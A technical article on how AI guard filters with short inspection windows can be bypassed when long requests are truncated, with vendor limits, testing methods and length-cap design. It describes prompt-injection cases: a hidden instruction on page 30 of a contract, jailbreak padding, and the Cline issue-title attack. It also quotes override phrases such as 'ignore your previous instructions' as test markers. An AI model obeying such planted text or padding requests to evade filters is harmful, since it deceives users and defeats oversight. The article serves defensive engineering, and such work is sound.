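# Length Limits, Refusal and Chunked Scanning for Requests Too Long for an AI Safety Filter

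## Why a safety filter may read less of a request than the model does

A guard filter is a classifier or moderation service that checks a request to an AI system before the main model reads it. Companies that build products on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use guard filters to catch requests for harmful material and attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. The filter is usually much smaller than the model it protects, and it can often read far less text at once. Some pipelines truncate the text to fit the filter's limit and leave the rest unchecked. Any harmful content in the rest then reaches the main model, which is called a truncation bypass. The main defences are setting a fixed length limit, refusing requests the filter cannot inspect in full, and scanning long requests in pieces.

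### The path of a request

Suppose someone pastes a report into a company's chat assistant and asks for a summary. The text goes first to a gateway, a program that receives and routes requests. The gateway assembles everything the main model will need: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns of the conversation, the pasted report and the new question. It sends some or all of this to the guard filter, which returns a label such as "benign" or "malicious", often with a score. If the label is acceptable, the gateway forwards the request to the main model. Otherwise, it blocks the request. The whole sequence of checks is called the guard pipeline. The gateway doesn't have to send the same text to the filter and the model, and a truncation bypass depends on the difference between what each receives.

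Both models read text in tokens, units that average about four characters of English. The context window is the most text the main model can read at once. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows*, this limit covers the system prompt, every message, tool results, images, documents, the definitions of the tools the model may call, and the answer it writes. A ten-word question late in a long conversation may therefore arrive with a hundred thousand tokens of history. The inspection window is the most text the guard filter can check in one call. Coverage is the share of the text sent to the main model that the filter has inspected.

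A model's window can be three orders of magnitude larger than a filter's. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a pair of small, freely available filters with a window of 512 tokens, or roughly one page of print, according to the developer page *Llama Prompt Guard 2*. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a window of one million tokens, which Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* equates with about 1,500 A4 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in TrustList's software directory. A single call to Llama Prompt Guard 2 would cover less than 0.06 per cent of a full GPT-6.2 Astra input.

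Llama Prompt Guard 2 has one of the narrower inspection windows, and the limits of commercial moderation services vary widely. Even a filter with a wide window can miss harmful content in a long request. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found that recall, the share of harmful inputs that a filter flags, fell by about 50 percentage points on average across 15 guard filters as the text around the harmful passage grew from 256 words to about 32,000.

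### Why guard filters are small

A guard filter runs on every request, including harmless ones, so any delay or expense it adds applies to all of a service's traffic. In the simplest arrangement, the user waits for the filter's result before the main model starts work. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every interaction with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which proposes a lightweight filter, argues that existing methods detect attacks well but can be too slow for live conversation.

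Meta's smaller filter is faster than its larger one but catches fewer attacks. The larger has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the smaller has 22 million, while frontier models are thousands of times larger. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, the larger filter takes 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens and the smaller one takes 19.3, according to hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of Meta's documentation. When both were set to flag 1 per cent of harmless inputs, the larger filter caught 97.5 per cent of the English attacks in Meta's private test and the smaller one caught 88.7 per cent.

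The price gap is even wider. Groq, which hosts models for others, prices the smaller filter at $0.03 per million tokens in its *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* listing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, about 270 times as much.

A small model could in principle have a long window, and some do. Meta's filters, however, belong to the BERT family of text classifiers, for which 512 tokens is the customary limit, and there is a general reason why long windows are expensive. Language models of the usual design relate each token to the others through a mechanism called attention, so the work per token rises with the length of the text. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, give the count of basic multiply-and-add operations for one token as

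P + 2 × n × h × d × L

where P is the number of weights the model applies to each token, n the number of layers, h the number of attention heads in a layer, d the size of each head and L the number of tokens in the context. For Qwen3-1.7B, an open model of the size that companies use for such side jobs, P is about 1.72 billion and the second term comes to roughly 115,000 operations for every token of context. At 16,000 tokens of context that term reaches 1.88 billion and overtakes the first. The formula describes a token that the model writes, but reading a long prompt involves the same growing attention cost. Doubling a text of that length more than doubles the work of checking it in one piece.

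Kramár and colleagues avoid the need for a separate context window by using probes, very small classifiers that take as input the internal signals the main model has already computed while reading. A probe can cover the whole text with almost no extra computation, and the team uses a larger model only when the probe's result is uncertain. Pairing a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. But probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones until the team changed their design. A company that rents its main model through a programming interface also normally has no access to the internal signals, so for most such companies the guard filter remains a separate model with its own length limit.

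### A 40-page contract

Suppose a purchasing manager uploads a 40-page contract to an assistant and asks for a list of unusual liability terms. On page 30, someone at the supplier has inserted a sentence in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions and report that the liability terms are standard. The gateway extracts the file's text and passes it to a guard filter with a 512-token inspection window, which ignores any text beyond that limit.

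How far that is depends on how many tokens a page holds. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, or 400 tokens a page, while Artificial Analysis uses a figure that works out at about 670. At those rates, the contract is 16,000 to 27,000 tokens long, and page 30 begins between tokens 11,600 and 19,400. The filter stops near the foot of page 1, after reading 2 or 3 per cent of the contract.

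The filter labels the request "benign", which is true of the page it read, and the gateway forwards all 40 pages to the main model. The contract fills less than 3 per cent of a million-token window, so the main model reads the planted sentence along with the rest. It may well ignore that sentence, since developers train models to resist such instructions, but the guard pipeline would have played no part in that. Even a filter with perfect recall on everything it read would have missed the sentence on page 30, and the log would show an ordinary completed check.

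Cost hardly justifies leaving part of the contract unchecked. At Groq's price, the smaller Meta filter could read the entire contract for less than a tenth of a cent, while Claude Fable 5.2 would cost 13 to 21 cents to read it once. The 512-token limit applies to each call, so the gateway could split the contract into 32 to 53 pieces and check them all. The larger filter would need three to five seconds to check them one after another, and much less if the gateway sent them in parallel, as Meta recommends for prompts over the limit.

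Users of guard filters noticed this weakness some time ago, though the evidence is less clear than the contract example. In *Long text is systematically not detected*, a public report on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gabrieleai described pasting in almost any Wikipedia article, adding an instruction to ignore previous instructions, and getting no alarm. The filter's developers replied that the limited context of BERT models was partly to blame. Truncation would explain the failure on a full-length article, but the sample in the report is only about 270 words, perhaps 360 tokens, so a 512-token window would have held all of it, including the hostile line. A likelier cause for the sample is the one Chen and colleagues studied, in which harmless text around an attack weakens the filter's response to it.

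### Text the user wrote and text a third party planted

The manager in the example did nothing wrong, and the attack came from somebody who never used the assistant. Meta's page distinguishes between jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a malicious instruction, typically typed by the user, that is designed to override a model's built-in safety features. A prompt injection uses untrusted text from third parties or users in the model's context window to make the model carry out unintended instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on an earlier generation of models, calls the third-party form an indirect prompt injection. The injected text may be in a file, a web page or the output of a tool.

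A user attempting a jailbreak can pad the request with filler until the harmful part falls beyond the inspection window, look at the answer, and try again with more filler. Someone who plants text in a contract usually gets one attempt and never sees the result, but doesn't need to add filler because the document is already long. A pipeline that checks only what the user typed would read the manager's one-line question and none of the contract.

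The two sources also need different standards. Microsoft's *Prompt Guard 86M*, a catalogue entry for the first version of Meta's filter, recommends leniency towards what users type, since people phrase requests in many ways, and a stricter setting for third-party content, which shouldn't contain anything that looks like a prompt. That first version had a separate label for injections. Meta dropped it in Llama Prompt Guard 2 because the category was too broad to be useful, and the newer filters flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The sentence on page 30 is an explicit attempt. A milder one, such as a note that summaries of the agreement should describe its liability terms as standard, might pass even if the filter read every page. How many attacks the filter catches therefore depends on its recall as well as on how much of the request it reads.

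Blocking a jailbreak inconveniences the person who attempted it, whereas blocking the contract leaves the manager without a summary because of something the supplier did.

### What a pipeline can do with an overlong request

When a request exceeds the inspection window, the gateway has four possible responses:

- It can cut the text for the guard filter only and send the whole of it to the main model, which keeps the check quick and the user undisturbed but opens a truncation bypass for everything after the cut.
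- It can reject the request, which keeps unread text away from the main model but turns away people with honest long documents.
- It can use chunked scanning, splitting the request into pieces that fit the inspection window and checking every piece, which preserves long requests at the price of more calls, more delay and more opportunities for a false alarm.
- It can pass the request on with a warning that part of it is unchecked, which lets work continue but protects nobody unless the main model, or a person, treats the unchecked part with more caution.

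Developers are already familiar with rejection for length. Anthropic's API returns the error "prompt is too long" whenever the input alone exceeds the model's context window. A length cap tied to the guard filter rejects requests in the same way, but at a much shorter length. A request is unscannable if the filter can't inspect some part of it because that part is too long, too large, impossible to decode or present only as a link. A pipeline needs a policy for all of these cases.

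The pipeline also needs a rule for checks that do not finish because the filter times out or returns an error. It can fail open, letting the request through to keep the service available during the fault, or fail closed, blocking the request to keep unchecked text out. Neither rule would have applied to the contract, because the filter finished checking page 1 without an error.

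## Finding out how much of a request the filter inspects

An operator can't tell from a completed check how much of the request the filter read. To find out, the operator lists every filter in the guard pipeline, notes each one's limit and its unit, looks up what each one returns for text over the limit, and then tests each filter, because the documentation may be incomplete or wrong.

### Listing the filters

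One service can contain several filters with different limits, so each filter's limit needs to be recorded separately. According to Google Cloud, its screening service for prompts and model responses, Model Armor, reads up to 65,536 tokens when it checks for prompt injections and jailbreaks, and up to about 130,000 when it checks for sensitive data. Only the sensitive-data filter would read an attack planted at token 100,000, and it isn't built to recognise one.

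The entry should also state which parts of the request the gateway sends to the filter, since any text it leaves out goes unchecked, whatever the request's length. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* explains how to connect a gateway called AISIX to Microsoft's moderation service. By default, AISIX's text moderation scans only the user's messages, and the operator has to change a setting to include system messages and tool output. When OpenAI moderates a request that involves tools, it checks the arguments and outputs of tool calls but not the tools' names, descriptions or schemas (the definitions of the data they accept). A bug can also keep text from reaching the filter. The changelog in Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* lists a September 2026 fix for a gateway whose filter plugins had failed to extract the prompt from one of OpenAI's request formats.

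### Bytes, characters, tokens and billing units

Suppliers state their limits in different units, and only some of these convert exactly.

The limit on Model Armor's sensitive-data filter is half a megabyte, which Google converts to 130,000 tokens of English. That holds roughly 500,000 characters of English but only about 170,000 of Chinese. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the internet, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters take three, and most emoji take four or more.

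Programs count characters in different ways. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* sets its limit in Unicode code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to letters and symbols. Java and JavaScript normally count in smaller units, so a single emoji often has a length of two. A text can therefore be under the limit by a gateway's count but over it by the filter's. TrueFoundry's *Azure Prompt Shield* describes a gateway that allows for such differences by sending Microsoft's filter at most 9,500 characters at a time, although the filter accepts 10,000.

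A text's token count depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens for a particular model. The main model and the guard filter usually have different tokenisers, so a count from one is only an estimate for the other.

Billing units may be unrelated to how much the filter can read. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* page defines a text record as up to 1,000 characters. A text at the 10,000-character limit therefore counts as ten records, which cost about 0.4 cents at the rate Turbo360 gives. Amazon's equivalent is the text unit, also 1,000 characters according to Wring's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Guide*.

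### A window with 510 usable tokens

The number of characters per token varies, which matters most for filters with small windows. BERT-type tokenisers add a special token at each end of a text, leaving 510 of Llama Prompt Guard 2's 512 tokens for the text itself. At four characters per token, that is 2,040 characters of ordinary English, or about 340 words.

If a programmer sets the gateway to send the filter 2,040 characters at a time, most pieces of ordinary English prose will nearly fill the window, and some will slightly overrun it. In a list of serial numbers or a block of compressed code, a token may cover only two characters, so the same 2,040 characters make 1,020 tokens and the filter reads only the first half. In a writing system that the tokeniser handles badly, each character may need its own token, and the filter reads only the first quarter.

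The average number of characters per token is a poor guide here because the attacker also chooses the text around the attack. A tokeniser that breaks unfamiliar text into single bytes normally produces no more than one token per byte, so a limit of 510 bytes would be safe for that type. But 510 bytes is only 170 Chinese characters, and English documents would need four times as many calls as with a limit of 2,040 characters. Counting tokens with the filter's own tokeniser before each call, including the two special tokens, takes fewer calls.

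### How a library can shorten the text without an error

If a piece is still too long, the result depends on the software that runs the filter. Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many developers use for models of this kind, has a tokeniser setting called `truncation`. When it is on, the tokeniser cuts any text over the maximum length, by default from the end. The classifier then returns an ordinary score for what remains, with no error to show that text is missing.

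When truncation is off, the tokeniser typically logs a warning and passes on the whole text. Depending on the model's design, the classifier may then crash or score a longer text than its developers trained it on. A programmer can stop the crash by turning truncation on, and the filter will then appear to work. An operator who runs a filter in-house should therefore search the code for `truncation`, `max_length` and any line that slices the text before the tokeniser receives it.

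Code written around a commercial service can have the same flaw. In *Moderation raises 429 rate limit error for long input* (2024), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant described a colleague's program that cut the last tenth of the text whenever the moderation service returned an error, then carried on with the rest. This stopped the errors, but the program no longer checked the end of the conversation. The participant instead split the text in half, checked each half and kept the higher score for each category of harm.

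### What commercial services return above their limits

An operator who uses a commercial service can't inspect the code, so they have to start from the supplier's documentation. The limits below are for a single ordinary call.

| Service | Documented limit for one text | Response to a longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters for the prompt, 10,000 for documents | An error |
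| Google Model Armor, attack filter | 65,536 tokens | A match if the filter found one, otherwise "skipped" |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, content filters | None listed, but a quota on text per second | A "too many requests" error, according to developers |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | None listed | Not documented |

**Azure Prompt Shields.** Microsoft's filter for jailbreaks and injections gives the clearest response to overlong input. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* guide says that any input over the limit produces an error, and a newer version lists excessive length among the causes of "400 Bad Request", the standard web code for a faulty request. This error is hard to confuse with a clean result, although a gateway set to fail open would still let the request through. The 40-page contract, at 64,000 to 108,000 characters, is far too long for one call.

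**Google Model Armor** returns a response that is easier to misread. According to Google Cloud, each filter returns `MATCH_FOUND` if it detects something, even in a text over the length limit. If it detects nothing, it returns `NO_MATCH_FOUND` for a text within the limit and `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` for a longer one. The operator should forward a request automatically only on `NO_MATCH_FOUND`, and needs a separate policy for skipped requests. A programmer may instead write a rule that blocks on `MATCH_FOUND` and forwards everything else, but that rule treats unchecked requests as clean, and anyone can trigger this by adding text.

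Model Armor also skips any file or image larger than 4 MB. It scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text, and Google Cloud's page describes no warning when there are more. A report with 300 links could come back with no match even though the filter did not scan the last 44.

The limits are harder to establish for **Amazon Bedrock Guardrails**. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* gives maximum lengths for the check that compares a model's answer with its source material. The source can be up to 50 or 100 text units long, depending on the region, and the answer up to five. For the content filters, the page gives only a rate limit, which is 200 text units a second in Northern Virginia and Oregon and as low as 25 in some other regions.

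A rate quota can still limit the length of a single request. A code change proposed for LiteLLM (2026), an open-source gateway, splits any text over 25,000 characters because Bedrock otherwise returned error 429, "too many requests". The lower of Amazon's rate quotas is 25 text units, or exactly 25,000 characters, so it probably explains the apparent length limit. If so, the limit varies by region and can rise if Amazon grants a larger quota. The error is also misleading, because programs normally respond to a 429 by waiting and trying again, which can't help if one request exceeds the whole quota.

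Bedrock gives operators a direct measure of coverage. According to AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, its response includes the number of characters "guarded" and the total number of characters. But the total can only include text that reached Bedrock. If the gateway sent page 1 of the contract to the filter and all 40 pages to the main model, Bedrock could report full coverage. Amazon also has a newer operation for running these checks. AWS's *Quotas* lists a limit of 1,500 calls a minute for it, but lists no limit on length.

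**OpenAI's moderation service.** Neither OpenAI's moderation guide nor its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a maximum text length. The model's page, *omni-moderation*, lists rate limits from 10,000 tokens a minute for new customers to 500,000 for the largest. If those limits also cap a single request, no customer could check a full GPT-6.2 Astra input of 922,000 tokens in one call.

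Users' experience with an older OpenAI moderation model doesn't settle how much of a request the filter inspects. In a 2024 forum thread, one person sent 2.5 million tokens and noticed only a longer wait. The person who had started the thread sent text that included Chinese and got a 429 error at 6,000 characters but not at 5,999. With a longer version of the text, waiting five minutes made no difference. According to the error message, the 6,000 characters amounted to 20,493 tokens. That is more than three tokens per character, while a common Chinese character has only three bytes, so the service was probably estimating the length incorrectly. In a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the same person found that Korean accounted for 0.5 per cent of the text but 66 per cent of the errors, so tests only in English could have missed the problem.

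OpenAI can also moderate text as part of a normal request to one of its main models. If that check fails, the response contains an error in place of the scores, and the program has to look for it. The main model generates its answer regardless, so the program can use the scores to withhold a harmful answer but not to keep the text from the model.

### How Model Armor's limits have changed

Limits change, so each entry in the operator's list needs a date. In May 2025, Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens for every filter. An overview from the following month gave 2,000 for prompt injections and jailbreaks but 10,000 for some other filters. Google Cloud also warned there that accuracy fell when a text exceeded the limit, "but no error is returned".

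On 28 July 2025 Google raised the limit for injections and jailbreaks to 10,000 tokens and introduced the "skipped" result. Google called this result `SKIP_DETECTION` in the release note but was using `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` in its Google Cloud documentation by August 2026, so a program that looks only for the first name would miss the second. On 25 August 2026 Google raised this limit again, to 65,536 tokens, and included the restriction to 256 web addresses in the same announcement.

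In June 2025 the planted sentence on page 30 of the contract, at token 11,600 or later, was far beyond the limit, and Model Armor would not have indicated this. A year later the sentence was still beyond the limit, but Model Armor would have marked the contract as skipped if it found nothing suspicious on the earlier pages. Since August 2026 the limit has been 65,536 tokens, which covers the whole contract but only 7 per cent of the longest input to GPT-6.2 Astra.

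Streaming, in which the gateway sends text in pieces, has also been generally available in Model Armor since July 2026. The real-time mode has no token limit, while the buffered mode has the same limits as an ordinary call. Two companies using the same filter can therefore have very different inspection windows, so the operator needs to record the mode as well as the product.

### When the documentation is wrong

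Even current and precise documentation may not match what the service does. J C (2025) reported such a case on Microsoft's support forum, in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*. Groundedness detection checks whether a given source supports a model's answer. It belongs to the same Azure service as Prompt Shields, though it isn't a guard filter for requests. Microsoft documented a limit of 7,500 characters, but J C found that the result changed from the expected "true" at 750 characters to "false" at 751. At 7,501 characters, the service returned the documented error.

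Ten days later a Microsoft moderator confirmed that this was a bug. Between 751 and 7,500 characters, the service returned results that looked normal but were unreliable. It returned an error only above 7,500 characters, so anyone who tested the documented limit with 7,501 characters would have concluded that it worked as described.

Microsoft's staff and its documentation have also given different limits for jailbreak detection. When Sergi (2024) asked about the limit in *jailbreak detection* in February, a moderator gave the default as 1,000 characters. Microsoft's guide to Prompt Shields, written for a version of the service dated the same month, gives 10,000.

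### Testing with a harmless marker

The operator can test how far into a text the filter detects anything by placing a short phrase that it is known to flag, the marker, at increasing depths in harmless text. For Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta supplies a suitable phrase that begins "Ignore your previous instructions" and ends in a blank where an attacker would name an unsafe action, so it contains no harmful request. The filter gives this phrase a score of 1.000, compared with 0.001 for "Hello, world!". For another filter, the operator can use an example from that supplier's documentation, after checking that the filter flags it when it is submitted alone.

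The surrounding text should be dull and varied, such as a public report. The operator first sends it without the marker, at each length in the test, to check that the filter doesn't flag it. The operator then keeps the total length fixed and moves the marker from the beginning to the end in regular steps. Suppose the marker is 20 tokens long and the filter truncates requests to 510 usable tokens. The filter receives the whole marker if the marker starts at token 491 or earlier. If it starts between tokens 492 and 510, the filter receives only part of it, and from token 511 onwards the filter receives none.

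Once the regular steps have shown roughly where detection stops, the operator can find the exact point by repeatedly halving the gap between the last depth where detection worked and the first where it failed. This takes about 15 calls for a text of 27,000 tokens. The regular steps should come first because halving assumes a single boundary, and a faulty service may have more than one.

J C's problem depended on the length of the whole text, so a second series should keep the marker at the beginning and add more and more harmless text after it. If the filter flags the marker in a short text but misses it in the same place in a long one, cutting off the end of the text can't be the cause. The service may have skipped the check, or the program may be keeping the end of the text and discarding the beginning. The harmless text may also have weakened the filter's response, as Chen and colleagues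 found.

If an in-house filter returns an exact score, the operator can tell weakening from truncation by changing a few words beyond the suspected cut. If the filter reads those words, the score will normally move a little, even when the label stays "benign". If they were cut, the filter receives the same input as before, so the score will be identical apart from small rounding differences. For the many commercial services that return only a yes or a no, the operator can fill everything beyond the suspected cut with copies of the marker. A filter that reads a long run of them will very probably flag the text.

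Each series should run twice, once directly against the filter and once through the gateway, as a user's request would. If the direct calls catch the marker at every depth and the calls through the gateway don't, the gateway is shortening the text, leaving part of it out or misreading the filter's response. The operator should save the complete response each time, because a summary of only "flagged" or "not flagged" would hide a result such as `EXECUTION_SKIPPED`. The series through the gateway should also cover other ways text arrives, such as an uploaded file, an earlier turn of the conversation and the output of a tool. At least one run should use Chinese or Korean text, because a limit converted from English characters is most likely to fail there.

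## Setting and enforcing a hard length cap

An operator who knows how much text the filter can read in one call can set a length cap at or below that limit and reject every longer request. The filter can then read the whole of any request that gets through, though it may still miss an attack. For Llama Prompt Guard 2, the highest such cap is 510 tokens, which would turn away almost every document. For Model Armor's attack filter, it is 65,536 tokens.

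A hard length cap fails if the gateway measures different text from what the main model reads. The cap has to cover everything the model will read, and the gateway has to send the filter exactly the text it measured.

### What the cap has to count

Suppose a conversation already holds 6,000 tokens of earlier turns. The user types a 30-token question, the assistant retrieves 3,000 tokens from a staff handbook, and a tool returns a 9,000-token log. The main model reads 18,030 tokens, but a cap on the latest message counts only 30 of them.

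Some products let the operator choose what the cap measures. Drupal's *Input Length Limit Guardrail*, an add-on for websites built with the Drupal publishing system, can measure either the last user message or the whole conversation. Only measuring the whole conversation helps against a truncation bypass. The default maximum is 5,000 characters or tokens, depending on another setting. Even 5,000 characters of English, about 1,250 tokens, is more than twice what Llama Prompt Guard 2 can process.

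Retrieved passages and tool results often arrive after the user's message has passed its check. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools, may call the main model dozens of times for one user request, with more text each time. The gateway therefore has to apply the cap to every call. If a tool result would push the total over the cap, the gateway can return an error to the agent instead, and the agent can ask the tool for a smaller portion.

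The operator can leave the fixed part of the system prompt out of both the length count and the filter's input, because the operator wrote it. This exception doesn't cover outside text that a program inserts into the prompt. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a blog post on security requirements for AI, describes how the researcher Adnan Khan showed in February 2026 that an attacker could compromise releases of the coding tool Cline. The attacker only had to open an issue (a public bug report) with a crafted title, which Cline's triage program copied into the prompt it gave to Claude.

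The gateway needs to decode files before it can count their text. A 200-kilobyte compressed archive may contain several megabytes of text, while a 5-megabyte PDF of scanned pages may contain very little. The count should also include text extracted from images or audio if the model will read it.

Normalisation, which converts different encodings of the same character to one standard form, also has to come before the count because it can change the length. Under one of the Unicode standard's forms, a single Arabic ligature becomes 18 characters. Stripping out invisible characters makes a text shorter. Normalisation also has a security purpose, since attackers use look-alike letters and invisible characters to get past simple filters. The main model should normally receive the normalised text. An operator may leave look-alike letters unreplaced in the main model's copy, because replacing them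 would garble genuine Russian or Greek. The filter still covers the whole text as long as the replacement only swaps one letter for another.

### The order of the checks

The first check should be a byte limit at the gateway, because counting bytes requires no decoding or tokeniser. The gateway can refuse a request based on its declared size, or stop reading once the request passes the limit, so it doesn't have to process a whole 500-megabyte body. The limit should be loose, because some tokenisers pack a long run of spaces or hyphens into one token, and a text with many bytes may still be under the token cap. A cap of 8,000 tokens corresponds to about 32 kilobytes of English, so a 128-kilobyte limit would leave a fourfold margin. File uploads need a separate, higher limit, plus a limit on the decoded text that stops the decoder partway if a small archive keeps expanding.

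The next check can use an estimated token count. Cloudflare's *Token counting* describes a firewall feature that estimates the tokens in each prompt and lets the operator block prompts above a threshold. Because the estimate can be too high or too low, this check should reject only prompts that are clearly over the cap. If the operator finds that estimates can be up to 25% too high, a threshold of 10,000 would avoid blocking requests that are within an 8,000-token cap.

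The gateway then assembles the full text, normalises it and counts it exactly with the filter's own tokeniser, with truncation turned off. A ready-made counter may use a different tokeniser. Protect AI's *Token Limit Scanner*, for example, counts with tiktoken, OpenAI's tokeniser library, which suits an operator controlling the cost of an OpenAI model but not one whose guard filter comes from another company. If the filter is a commercial service with a limit in characters, the exact count has to be in characters too.

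The filter runs only after the count, and the gateway forwards the same text to the main model. No program may add anything in between. If a retrieval step runs after the count, or the model later opens a link, the new text needs its own count and filter check.

### Reporting the error

A useful rejection states both the limit and the measured length. A user told only that a text is too long has to guess how much to cut, and may resubmit it several times. FriendliAI's *What is context length, and what limits apply to it?* gives an example of an error that includes the number of tokens received and the maximum. If the error shows 9,200 tokens against a limit of 8,000, a user knows to remove about an eighth of the text, and a program can use the same numbers to split it.

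The user in the earlier example typed one line and would be puzzled by an error saying the request was 18,030 tokens long. In such cases the error should say how many tokens came from the conversation, the files and the tools, and a chat window can add a rough equivalent in pages. Stating the limit does little to help an attacker, who still can't get a longer request to the model.

The error also needs a status code that programs will interpret correctly. LatticeFlow AI's *Input Size Limits*, an automated test of model services, sends a request over the declared token limit. The service passes if it returns code 413 ("Content Too Large"), 400 ("Bad Request") or an equivalent, and fails if it processes the request.

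Many services trim overlong text and carry on, which spares the user an error but goes against the general rule in web security. LIMSWiki's *Truncation attacks, trimming attacks* recommends treating overlong input as an error and, where truncation is unavoidable, checking the shortened value and using only that. Its example is a login system that checks a name against a blocklist and then shortens it, which can turn an allowed name into a banned one. In a truncation bypass, the program instead checks the shortened text and uses the full text.

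To follow the second half of the rule, a gateway could trim the request for both the filter and the model. The model would then receive only text the filter had checked, but its answer could be wrong without any sign of it. Keeping only the first 20 pages of the purchasing manager's contract would remove both the planted sentence on page 30 and any liability clause after page 20. The manager would get a list of unusual terms that looked complete but might not be.

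Commercial products differ in how they handle input over their limits. According to Box's developer documentation, the file-storage company's AI service usually truncates such input and processes what it can instead of returning an error. For a question about a single file, it ignores any text beyond 2 megabytes. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic mode that ranks pieces of the supplied documents by relevance and drops the least relevant until the rest fits. It never drops the last few messages, and it returns a "too many tokens" error if the text still doesn't fit. Developers using Cohere can at least choose whether to turn this mode on. An operator who allows trimming should tell the user which parts the model read.

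### OWASP's guidance on input size

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security standards, recommends input limits in several documents, mainly to control resource use. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the tenth entry in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications, calls for strict validation so that inputs "do not exceed reasonable size limits". OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list on 3 August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, unbounded consumption ranks sixth in the new edition and prompt injection remains first.

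OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is more detailed, with 191 testable requirements. Each has a level from 1, for every AI system, to 3, for systems such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems. One chapter covers input validation. The *AI Security Controls Inventory*, an appendix to a pre-release version, lists "token and byte limit enforcement" as requirement 2.4.2. It also lists limits on the size of messages sent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. One of the common pitfalls it names is failing to validate tool outputs before they return to an agent's context.

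Anyone citing these requirements should check their numbers against version 1.0, because the draft described in the blog post had 14 chapters and the final version has 12. The numbering also differs between drafts. Requirement 2.7.2 covers text extracted from images and audio in the blog post, but malware scanning in the inventory.

The inventory gives no figure for the token or byte limit, so a supplier can truthfully report that it enforces a size limit even if that limit is far above what its guard filter can read. A buyer should ask for both the size limit and the amount of text the filter can read. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* makes a related complaint that the draft required screening for prompt injection without specifying a detection rate or an acceptable rate of false alarms.

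### Choosing the number

The operator has to weigh how long real requests are against how much scanning the service can afford. The filter itself sets an upper bound. For a filter that checks each request in one call, the highest acceptable cap is

C = min(W, R, B / (N × p))

where W is the inspection window in usable tokens, R is the greatest length at which the filter's recall is still acceptable, B is the daily budget for scanning, N is the number of requests a day and p is the price of scanning one token. The last term assumes the worst case, in which every request is as long as the cap allows.

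R can be much smaller than W. Chen and colleagues found that the recall of WildGuard-7B, an open guard filter, fell from 86 per cent at 256 words to 76 per cent at about 1,000 and 14 per cent at about 4,000. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's recall was still 81 per cent at 4,000 words and 69 per cent at 32,000. An operator using WildGuard might reasonably set the cap near 1,000 words, even if the software accepts longer requests.

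To find out what share of requests a cap of C tokens would refuse, the operator can log the length of every assembled request for a few weeks, without storing the text, and calculate the share longer than C. The operator should measure length with the filter's tokeniser and record each request's source. The operator should collect this data before enforcing a cap, because users who know about a limit shorten their texts to fit it. If a cap is already in force, the log must include rejected requests.

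For example, a service might receive 100,000 requests a day and have $80 a day to spend on scanning at $0.10 per million tokens. Its filter accepts up to 65,536 tokens and has acceptable recall up to 64,000, but the budget covers only 8,000 tokens per request, so the cap is 8,000. If 2 per cent of requests are longer, the service refuses 2,000 a day.

The figure varies widely between kinds of traffic, and 2 per cent is only the average. The table splits the same requests into ordinary chat, file uploads and trusted accounts (such as customers whose identity the operator has verified), and compares a single cap with a separate cap for each group.

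| Traffic | Requests a day | Refused with one cap of 8,000 tokens | Separate cap, in tokens | Refused with separate caps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 90,000 | 450 (0.5%) | 4,600 | 1,080 (1.2%) |
| File upload | 8,000 | 1,200 (15%) | 32,000 | 240 (3%) |
| Trusted accounts | 2,000 | 350 (17.5%) | 64,000 | 40 (2%) |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 (2%) | | 1,360 (1.4%) |

With a single cap, more than one upload in seven fails, and the 40-page contract, at 16,000 to 27,000 tokens, would be among them. Separate caps for chat and uploads let the contract through and reduce refusals overall by about a third. The maximum daily scanning load barely changes, from 800 million tokens to 798 million. Chat refusals more than double, though many of those users could submit the same text as a file. If they do, upload traffic grows and the operator has to recalculate the budget.

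A trusted account can have a higher cap, but its requests still need to go through the filter because a trustworthy user can submit text that someone else wrote. For example, a purchasing manager might paste in a supplier's document without noticing a malicious instruction on page 30.

The operator should count distinct users as well as refusals, because one badly written program that resubmits the same file every minute would account for 1,440 refusals a day. The operator could run the cap for a week without enforcing it, record which requests it would have refused, then look at who sent them and why. The length of people's documents and code files varies a great deal with their work. If many legitimate requests exceed the cap, the operator can look for a filter with a wider window or scan in chunks. With chunked scanning, the cap depends on how many chunks the service will pay to scan.

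### Limiting cost and very long attacks

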